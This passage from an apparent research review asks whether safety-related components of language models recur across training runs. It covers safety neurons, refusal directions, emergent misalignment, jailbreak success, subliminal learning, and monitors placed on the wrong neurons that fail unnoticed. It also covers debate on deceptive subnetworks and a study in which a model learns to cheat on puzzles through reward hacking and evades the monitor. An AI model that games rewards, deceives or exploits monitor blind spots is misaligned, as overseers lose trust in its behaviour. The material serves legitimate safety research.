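- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran a search three times under each of five input conditions in five Pythia models. Of the connections common to all five conditions, 57% to 82% appeared in all three searches. Of those found under only one condition, about 1% did.
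- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different inputs to the same task. Median reuse of large components, such as attention heads, was 78% or 89% depending on the search method, while the circuits mostly did not reuse the same neurons.

The second result follows partly from how the connections were selected, since a connection that turns up under five conditions is one that the search finds easily. The third result is also limited, because a model has far fewer heads than neurons, so two selections of heads overlap more by chance. Still, the neuron result is a reason for caution when comparing masks. If the important neurons within a single network change from one input to the next, a difference between two networks could come from the choice of inputs.

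A fair comparison between seeds would repeat the search several times in each network, match the components, and compare the overlap between networks with the overlap between repeated searches of the same network. The result is evidence that the networks differ only if the overlap between networks is lower. He and colleagues' exhaustive tests avoid variation between searches for the components they cover, so their recurrent networks are some of the cleanest evidence that different seeds produce different circuits.

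### Whether functions recur more reliably than positions

Across independent training runs, the functions of components recur more reliably than their positions. This is almost inevitable in hidden layers, because the numbering of neurons and heads is arbitrary in each run. How closely components from different runs agree once a researcher has matched them is still an open question.

Some specialised heads seem to recur widely. For example, researchers have found induction heads in many language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token after it will come next. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four seeds of a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. In one seed, two of the second-layer heads are induction heads. The researchers measured how strongly each head's weights affect the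 prediction of different tokens, then drew a map for each seed that places tokens with similar profiles close together. All four maps grouped the same kinds of token, such as numbers, word endings and repeated sequences, in the same regions. The comparison is mainly visual, though, and in the seed they describe in detail a single dimension accounts for 95% of the variation, so the maps may mostly reflect coarse structure.

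Evidence is mixed on whether similar components appear at similar depths in different networks. The heads in Bali's study and the neurons in Gurnee's mostly had their best matches at similar depths in other seeds. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models on two programming languages and found that both models had circuits for the same concepts, but the circuits were in different layers and built up differently from layer to layer. Those models differed in more than their seeds, so this result does not contradict the seed comparisons, but it suggests that agreement about depth may depend on a shared architecture and training recipe.

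Functions match across seeds better than components partly because they are described more broadly, which leaves two networks less room to differ. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for representations by ordering tests from weak to strong, so that any pair of networks that passes a strong test also passes the weaker ones. For example, if one network stretches the distances between inputs without changing their order, each input keeps the same nearest neighbours, but CKA can fall. Two studies using different tests can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models without either being wrong.

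The choice of test also depends on what a researcher wants to explain. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that studying a phenomenon across seeds means treating the details of each seed as noise. That is reasonable for a theory of how language models learn, but a mask consists almost entirely of such details. A shared algorithm or feature is therefore weak evidence that one run's mask will fit another.

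## Whether safety-related weights and directions recur across runs

Researchers have traced refusal, harmful compliance and related behaviours to small parts of language models. These parts tend to recur across models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Only one study seems to have compared refusal across independent pretraining runs. In that study, the directions in the models' internal activity that govern refusal were unrelated between runs until the researchers rotated one run's coordinates to fit another's.

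### Safety neurons and safety-critical weights

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues studied Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion weights each. They fine-tuned each model to follow instructions, then trained it further to prefer harmless answers, and ranked its neurons by how much their activity differed between the two versions. To test the top neurons, they copied their activity from the safer version into the less safe one while the latter wrote its answers. Copying the activity of 20,000 neurons (2.9% to 5.7% of the total) brought the less safe version to over 90% of the safer one's safety performance. Copying the activity of random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect.

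When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds, the sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%, while random sets of the same size would overlap by about 3% to 6%. But all five runs of a model started from the same pretrained weights, and the fine-tuning method left those weights unchanged and only multiplied each neuron's activity by a learned factor, so there was little room for neurons' roles to change. The overlap might be lower if training could change every weight, but the researchers did not test this. They also found a sparse set in each of the three model families, but neurons in different families have no common numbering, so this shows only that sparsity recurs.

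The name "safety neurons" may also be too narrow, because about 15,000 of them were among the neurons that changed most when the researchers trained the models to be helpful.

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the safeguards in two Llama 2 chat models depended on about 3% of individual weights, which mattered little for ordinary tasks. Freezing these weights protected the safeguards only against small amounts of further fine-tuning, perhaps because larger changes create ways to bypass the original mechanism. The study did not compare runs with different seeds.

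The location of safety behaviour can also change within one model. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes making safety training more robust by gradually removing the neurons it depends on most and retraining the model, which spreads the behaviour over more neurons. Some models may have spare neurons from the start. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which covers ten models that process both images and text, compares each candidate neuron with 300 control neurons and repeats the search to find backups that take over from the first ones. Without such a search, two runs could appear to have different safety neurons when they differ only in which neurons mainly produce the behaviour and which are backups.

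### Weights that harmful answers depend on

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once its refusals have failed. They estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers, excluded the weights that matter for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. Zeroing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers and left most other abilities largely intact. Zeroing random weights of similar magnitude, or the next weights in the ranking, did not have this effect.

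Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights in this mask are necessary for the harmful behaviour. Unlike the weights kept in a winning ticket, they are not enough for the whole task, since a model reduced to them alone stops working. Even their necessity is limited, because further training could largely restore the harmful behaviour after they are removed.

The masks for different kinds of harm had much in common. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the masks for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, but a harm mask and one for trivia questions shared almost nothing. Removing the weights found for one kind of harm usually reduced the others too. All these comparisons were within a single trained model.

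In successive versions of OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, harmful answers became clearly separable from useful abilities only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Part of the pattern therefore comes from safety training rather than pretraining. Orgad and colleagues did not test whether a second round of safety training would concentrate harmful compliance in the same weights.

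### Directions behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can cause emergent misalignment, where the model behaves badly on unrelated topics. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They subtracted the average activity during one kind of answer from the average during the other.

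According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. A value of 1 means the same direction, and random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of 0. Soligo and colleagues also suppressed misalignment in one model using the direction from another.

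These models came from the same pretrained model, and their datasets were similar. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied data, using one Olmo model and one Qwen model, each with 32 billion weights.

| Pretrained model | Data for the two fine-tuned versions | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice; financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
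| Olmo | Financial advice; insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice; unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice; the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice; the unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Sharing a pretrained model is not enough to make these directions agree. Rewriting the medical advice as code nearly halved the similarity between directions, although the content stayed the same. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version raised it to 15.3%.

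The behaviour itself does not always recur across runs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce emergent misalignment in 12 open models, nearly all with two fine-tuning seeds. The misalignment appeared with both seeds in only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3 model, and with one seed in three others.

#### Shared heads and a reused mask

Where emergent misalignment does appear, some of the same components can contribute to it in different fine-tuned versions of a model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the model's activity in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in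 the top five for all three versions, compared with about 0.001 expected if the top fives were random.

To test the heads' causal role, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
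|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Haseeb and Tahir also exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between versions. On fixed answers, an output taken from another version had 59% to 119% of the effect of the version's own output. These tests used only nine prompts, and all three runs used the same seed and trained only small matrices added to the frozen pretrained weights. They note that their results do not establish that the same heads would recur across independent training seeds.

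Orgad and colleagues came closest to reusing a mask. They found the weights that contribute to emergent misalignment on one topic, set them to zero in the original model, and then fine-tuned it on a different topic. In most cases the new model showed less general misalignment but still learned the narrow behaviour. Pruning random weights or the weights behind harmful compliance did not help. Both fine-tuning runs started from the same model, so the mask could be applied without matching neurons.

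*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that this kind of agreement arises because fine-tuning uses structure that pretraining already created. If this is right, a new pretraining run could produce an equivalent structure in different coordinates, so neither the mask nor the direction would fit it unchanged.

### Refusal in separately pretrained models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested refusal across pretraining runs. They used models with about a billion weights, pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset. Each seed set the initial weights and the data order. They gave every model the same safety training with two further seeds, which produced 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 prompts designed to get past its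 safeguards. The table shows how closely these rates agreed between two models, after a correction for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different safety-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, from different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run changed which prompts got past a model's safeguards far more than a new safety-training seed did. Changing the data as well made little further difference to which prompts succeeded, although the data strongly affected how often a model failed overall.

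Chang and colleagues also repeated one model's pretraining twice with its original seed. Runs with the same seed can still differ because graphics processors don't always perform calculations in the same order, which causes small rounding differences that can grow during training. The three runs from one seed correlated at 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds on the same data. In a separate test, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order brought no measurable benefit. For this behaviour, two models agree closely when they share trained weights, but sharing initial random weights adds very little.

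The team compared internal activity in 12 model versions built on three of the pretraining runs. For each version, they computed a refusal direction as the difference between its average activity on harmful and harmless instructions. Directions from the same pretraining run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Between runs, the average was −0.021, and every pair was within 0.046 of zero. A direction taken unchanged from another run had almost no effect on refusal, but after a rotation it had at least half the effect of the model's own direction in 11 of the 12 versions.

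This fits McCann's finding that a rotation aligns much of the activity of independently trained transformers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a similar match between models with different architectures. Random directions moved by the same rotation had much less effect.

However, the match is incomplete. The rotated directions closest to a model's own did not consistently have the largest effects, so Chang and colleagues do not claim that the two runs use the same direction. The runs also responded differently to individual prompts. The strength of the refusal signal on each prompt correlated at 0.93 to 0.98 between versions from the same run, but at only 0.42 to 0.67 between runs. These differences partly predicted which of two models would refuse a prompt.

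Refusal may also involve several directions, some of which are harder to measure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, within a model, estimates of the direction for harmful requests from small samples of prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the estimate from the full set. Estimates of the direction for mistaken refusals of harmless requests were much less stable. As with circuits, a comparison between runs therefore needs a baseline from repeated measurements within each run.

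Chang's models are small for 2026, and the automatic judge often counted refusals as compliance. Human labels on four models still showed that versions from the same run agreed more closely than versions from different runs. Chang and colleagues say nobody had previously compared refusal across pretraining runs on the same data. Nobody seems to have run comparable tests yet for safety neurons, honesty, or the weights behind harmful compliance. Nobody seems to have moved a mask of safety-related weights from one pretraining run to another either, with or without neuron matching.

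### Subliminal learning and the shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found another effect that depends on whether two models came from the same pretrained model, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers often came to prefer the same animal, even though the sequences contained no reference to it. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different pretrained models.

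Their theory explains why a shared start should help. In a simple version, both models start with weights θ, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimises half the squared difference, one gradient step of size η changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

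Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student cannot move against the teacher's change, and it moves partly along it whenever their outputs differ. A student with other weights has a different *J*, so the overlap can be positive or negative. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes a related argument, that networks may need very similar starting points to develop the internal structures that carry the trait.

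The theory of subliminal learning does not require the teacher's and student's neurons to have the same positions. If we renumbered the student's neurons before training, each gradient step would be renumbered in the same way and the student would still learn the same trait. Subliminal learning can show that two models' weights are related, but not whether the same pruning mask would fit both without first matching their neurons.

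Later attempts to move traits between different models gave mixed results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a student could pick up some of its teacher's skill at counting letters, but only if both came from the same pretrained model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats led a Qwen student to name cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none before training.

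*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the initial weights and the data separately in Pythia models with 160 million weights and OLMo models with a billion. The table shows the percentage of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median gain among those students in percentage points. "Data" means the order of the data for Pythia and the dataset for OLMo.

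| What teacher and student share | Pythia, students above all controls | Pythia, median gain | OLMo, students above all controls | OLMo, median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, so shared initial weights are not necessary. Sharing them helped in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo. Sharing the whole pretrained model helped much more, much as it did for refusal in Chang's experiments. But when teacher and student came from the same early stage of Pythia's pretraining, transfer was still weak, and it rose sharply only at later stages.

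Some of the transfer may not depend on closely related weights. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. When teacher and student were the same model, these random sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Different models might respond similarly to such frequencies, which could explain some of the weak transfer between them.

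The training method matters too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adapters, the small added matrices that many experiments train instead of the full model. But Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all of Pythia's weights with plain gradient descent. In another experiment, students learned from the teacher's next-word probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, and those that shared the teacher's pretrained model had no consistent advantage. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

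Tang and colleagues also found that one set of models in the public PolyPythias collection, which were supposed to differ only in their initial weights, had all started from the same weights. The team had to train two new models for its comparison. Anyone who used the released set to test whether a component recurs from new initial weights would not have varied those weights.

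## What mask reuse would imply for auditing and editing AI systems

Suppose an auditor traces an unwanted behaviour, such as writing harmful answers, to certain weights in one language model. If masks carried over between training runs, the auditor might infer that the behaviour has a stable site, meaning that it sits in the same place in every model of that design. Developers could then monitor or delete those weights in each new model. But a reusable mask would not be enough to justify this, because the inference needs four premises:

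- In one trained model, a small set of weights produces the behaviour.
- An auditor can find the corresponding weights in the next model without repeating the search.
- The behaviour depends on those weights, so removing them removes or weakens it.
- The behaviour stays in those weights when developers train the model further.

A site can satisfy some of these premises and fail others. Orgad and colleagues greatly reduced harmful answers by removing the weights they had found, but further training largely brought the behaviour back. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, cite a similar finding by Lo and colleagues that models pruned to remove a concept relearned it very quickly. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the precise subnetwork for a task is very hard to identify after training, so pruning may miss part of it.

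A winning ticket shows only that the weights kept after pruning are sufficient to learn a task. Other weights may be sufficient too, as researchers found when they trained random sets of a language model's weights. Training can therefore still produce the same behaviour in many other ways after one sufficient set is protected or deleted.

### Masks chosen for overall accuracy

Most masks in the pruning literature provide little information about any single behaviour. Iterative magnitude pruning, which Paul and colleagues analysed, selects weights by their size, and researchers judge the result by the network's overall accuracy. If a behaviour affects 10 out of 10,000 test inputs, losing it completely lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is often less than the difference between two seeds, so the pruned network could still count as matching the full one.

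A mask that preserves the behaviour does not isolate the weights responsible for it, because the same weights also support everything else the network does. If the behaviour appears after the subnetwork is retrained, the subnetwork may have learned it again from the training data.

To locate one behaviour, a researcher has to choose weights by their effect on that behaviour, as Orgad and colleagues did within one model. The experiments that moved masks between independent runs used masks chosen for general performance, so even perfect transfer would not have shown that a particular behaviour depends on the same weights in each run.

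### Carrying a finding to a new model

An auditor might want to carry over a monitor (a program that reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm), a weight edit, or an audit result such as "this model refuses these requests" from one training run to another. The table shows three ways masks for a behaviour could be reused and what each would make possible.

| How masks can be reused | Monitor | Weight edit | Audit result |
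|---|---|---|---|
| At the same positions in independent runs | Copy it and test it | Copy it and test it | Reuse the location, but retest the behaviour |
| In independent runs after neuron matching | Convert it and recalibrate it | Use the matched weights as candidates | Use the location as a lead, but retest the behaviour |
| Only among models trained from one pretrained model | Copy it within the family and retest it | Copy it within the family and retest it | Reuse the location within the family, but retest the behaviour |

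The evidence suggests that masks can't be reused at the same positions across independent runs, though that would be the most convenient kind of reuse. Masks from independent runs overlap about as much as random ones, and refusal directions from separate pretraining runs are unrelated until a researcher rotates them.

An auditor who wrongly assumes that positions carry over from one training run to another may not notice the mistake. Deleting the wrong 40,000 weights from a model with 8 billion does almost no damage, so the edited model passes its general tests and the edit looks precise, even though the unwanted behaviour remains. A monitor on the wrong neurons can also fail without anyone noticing. The auditor needs to test both the edit and the monitor on examples known to produce the behaviour in the new model, which may be hard to find if the behaviour is rare or deliberately hidden.

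Neuron matching can narrow the search, but a good average match is not enough. If 100 of the 10,000 neurons in a layer carry the behaviour, a matching could pair all 100 wrongly and still be 99% correct. The auditor therefore has to check the matched neurons directly, by comparing their responses and then removing them. In a transformer, the auditor may also need to rotate the coordinates. Chang and colleagues' rotated refusal directions worked well enough to guide a search, but the match was too imprecise to certify an edit.

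Bali and colleagues argue that circuits must be robust across training runs before developers can rely on them for oversight. In their models, the middle layers had the least stable attention heads, so a monitor built on those heads would be especially risky to reuse on a model from another run. Even when the circuits match well, one model's audit result cannot be assumed to hold for another, because models pretrained on the same data with different seeds can differ in which prompts defeat their safeguards.

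The evidence for reuse is strongest among models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. In one test of such models, the safety neurons overlapped almost completely, although the fine-tuning method limited how much they could differ. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, removing a misalignment direction from one model after finding it in another from the same family more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers. The targeted components therefore need retesting after each round of training, including a search for backup components that could perform the same function.

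An auditor can also compare models with their shared parent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's internal activity, from which simple tools can identify the subject. An auditor could use these differences from the parent to decide what to investigate in a new member of the family, at least after narrow training. A new pretraining run starts a new family, to which the earlier positions no longer apply.

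Nobody knows how far most published circuits carry over to other models or training runs. Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit analyses cover a single model, often at a single point in training, so a circuit found in GPT-2 Small may not exist in GPT-2 Medium or in the same model trained from another seed.

Methods that are not weight-based also require retesting. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) notes that developers already have to retune refusal training and harmful-request classifiers for every release. If a behaviour's location in the network carried over to a new model, an auditor could find it faster but would still have to test that model.

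### Whether unwanted subnetworks exist before training

In 2021, writers on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum debated whether harmful subnetworks might be present from the start. Abram Demski raised the possibility in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. He was concerned with deceptive systems, which behave well during training but change their behaviour when an opportunity arises. His argument has four steps:

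1. Call the real training process T.
2. A clever designer could construct another process, T′, that produces nearly the same behaviour on T's examples but harmful behaviour on others. Data-poisoning attacks, which plant hidden triggers in a network, work much like this.
3. If training succeeds by finding a lottery ticket, the ticket that makes T′ work is already in the network when T begins.
4. That ticket also performs well on T's examples, so T has no reason to reject it and may well select it.

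Demski originally meant this as an argument against a strong form of the lottery ticket hypothesis because he thought the conclusion was silly, but he later became less sure that it was. If the conclusion is right, it undermines safety plans that assume a new network is not deceptive and then try to keep it that way throughout training.

Commenters objected that harmless tickets might outnumber the deceptive one and determine what the network does. They also objected that the ticket might become deceptive only through T′, just as an ordinary person who could be brainwashed into killing on hearing a codeword is not a killer now. Demski agreed that this second objection fits the original hypothesis, in which tickets still need training, and that it would remove the concern. Commenters also argued that a slight tendency to deceive might not grow, since a network may have to be fairly good at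 deception before it gains anything from it.

Demski thought the brainwashing objection worked less well against a version of the hypothesis that John Wentworth had proposed in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Wentworth doubted that a random network contains anything as specific as a circuit for recognising dogs. In his version, the tickets are possible changes to the weights instead of subnetworks. If θ₀ is the initial weights and Δ is a change to them, the network's output on an input *x* is approximately

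f(x, θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δ · ∇f(x, θ₀),

where ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. Every Δ gives a different function, and training looks for one that fits the data. The approximation relies on research suggesting that the weights of very large networks change little during training. Many values of Δ usually fit, and Wentworth wrote that SGD in effect picks one at random.

If so, a deceptive function that fits the training data is among the tickets from the start. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Alex Flint's review of the debate, quotes a commenter who goes further, arguing that we should expect training to produce deception if deceptive functions that fit the data outnumber well-behaved ones. Nobody in the debate showed that deceptive functions are more numerous, and the conclusion also assumes that training is equally likely to arrive at any function that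 fits the data.

### Existence does not show selection

A network with 266,000 weights has 2 to the power 266,000 possible masks, or about 10 to the power 80,000. With so many masks, it is unsurprising that some subnetwork computes almost any given function. The strong-ticket theorems show that a wide enough random network contains an approximation of every target network of a given shape. It therefore contains both honest and deceptive subnetworks, so we cannot infer from their existence which behaviour training will produce.

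A subnetwork that exists in this sense may also have no influence on the full network. Wentworth argued in the comments on his post that pruning changes what a circuit computes. He imagined so many connections between each pair of neurons that pruning could leave any total weight between them. A mask could then produce any circuit of that size, so it would be odd to say that the original network already contained a useful one. Flint adds in a review that each neuron's output mixes the outputs of exponentially many subnetworks, so a particular subnetwork's output may not appear at any neuron. It is unclear why SGD would strengthen a subnetwork whose output appears nowhere in the full network.

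Training can also favour one solution over another even when both fit the data. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including 10 and −9, but that pair outputs 10 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts, so if they start at zero, they both end at 0.5. It reaches 10 and −9 only if w₁ starts 19 higher than w₂, which cannot happen when the starting weights are small.

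In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) tested whether a good subnetwork is enough for training to succeed. They trained small networks with four hidden neurons to imitate another network of the same size, and kept the starting weights that led to an essentially perfect result. They then added one neuron with random weights to each set and trained again. Only about 65% of these larger networks succeeded, although every one contained a subnetwork that would have succeeded alone.

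They also tested the idea that a larger network trains better because it contains more tickets. A layer of eight neurons contains 70 different groups of four. If each group failed independently 90% of the time, all 70 would fail together in only about 0.06% of runs. In the experiments, failures became rarer with width, but far more slowly than this calculation predicts. The groups are not independent, because they share neurons and all respond to the same overall error. Martinelli and colleagues argue that extra neurons help mainly by giving gradient descent more directions in which to escape bad solutions.

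These results weaken Demski's third and fourth steps, but they do not show that trained networks will be safe. Training could gradually build a deceptive system even if the random network contained nothing like one. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a later survey on the same forums, notes that alignment researchers had said little about the evidence for the hypothesis or its implications.

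### Choosing the weights before training

Developers can avoid part of the search by deciding in advance which weights will learn a behaviour or a body of knowledge. Cloud and colleagues proposed a general method for this, gradient routing. In its simplest form, each example *x* changes the weights by

−η m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x),

where η is the learning rate, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss and m(x) is a mask that depends on the example. This mask blocks updates instead of setting weights to zero, so the whole network still helps to produce the output.

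To make knowledge removable, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to the network, send the updates from selected words mainly to those neurons, and delete the neurons after training. They tested this on a network trained on children's stories, trying to remove what it had learned about stories with forests and trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, the method removed more of this knowledge than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data did. It also made the network worse at the remaining stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers had routed to the added neurons.

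The proposed explanation is an effect called absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned something useful from labelled examples, they also help with similar unlabelled ones. That leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about the subject.

The method also worked in a language model with 0.7 billion weights, but less cleanly. The researchers routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially hurt the model's performance more on ordinary web text than on biology text, so the model needed a little more training to recover. After this recovery training and further training on two biology examples, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on biology text and 0.032 above it on web text. In a forum discussion of *Gradient Routing*, the researchers accepted a criticism of their retraining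 test and reported a gap of about 0.1 from a revised test.

They also routed two behaviours in a small grid game, where an agent should reach diamonds and avoid ghosts but the trainer only sometimes sees which one it reached. Their agent did better than an ordinarily trained one when the trainer could rarely see the outcome. However, *Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight* reports that stopping ordinary training early worked about as well.

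#### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 ordinary neurons for the knowledge they wanted to remove. Training then treated three kinds of data differently:

- Examples labelled as the unwanted subject updated only the reserved weights.
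- Examples labelled as safe passed through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest learned to work without them.
- Unlabelled examples updated everything as usual.

Researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, leaving 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The remaining network had learned only as much Spanish from the unlabelled text as an ordinary network would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

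In a second test, they removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on a mix of biology and other articles to see how quickly the knowledge returned. The strict filtering in the table also excludes medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
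| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The removal was therefore as durable as strict filtering, but the knowledge still returned. Training needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues call the work a proof of concept because they used small models and measured the loss on text instead of dangerous abilities. They also expect that a user could supply the missing information in a prompt, as with filtered models.

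#### Larger models and unwanted behaviour

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several removable modules in one model, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting a module gave results close to training without data on that module's subject. The gap between the full model and the one with a module deleted grew with size, but larger models still did better on the removed subjects than smaller ones. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

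They also repeated their small-scale tests on children's stories with three seeds. Because the developers choose each module's position, they know where it is in every run. The order of the neurons inside it doesn't matter, because deleting the module removes all of them. This meets the second premise without neuron matching, but only for the module as a whole. A finding about one neuron inside it would still apply only to that run.

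In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in several ways, only one of which their monitor detected. When they penalised detected cheating, the model learned a different way to cheat, which it used on about 26% of attempts.

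Routing instead sent the updates from detected cheating to a removable set of neurons. The model used the detectable trick on up to 38% of attempts before those neurons were deleted. Deleting them cut cheating of all kinds almost to zero, and when cheating was impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before this training. Without routing, deleting the same neurons left cheating at roughly 22%.

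Routing can fail in several ways. If the model cheats on every attempt, it gets no training on the honest solution. Useful skills can end up in the neurons that developers later delete, and undetected kinds of cheating can survive the deletion if they have too little in common with the detected kinds. Routing also requires developers to anticipate a behaviour and recognise at least some examples of it during training. If a finished model was trained without routing, an auditor still has to search for the parts of the network responsible for the behaviour.
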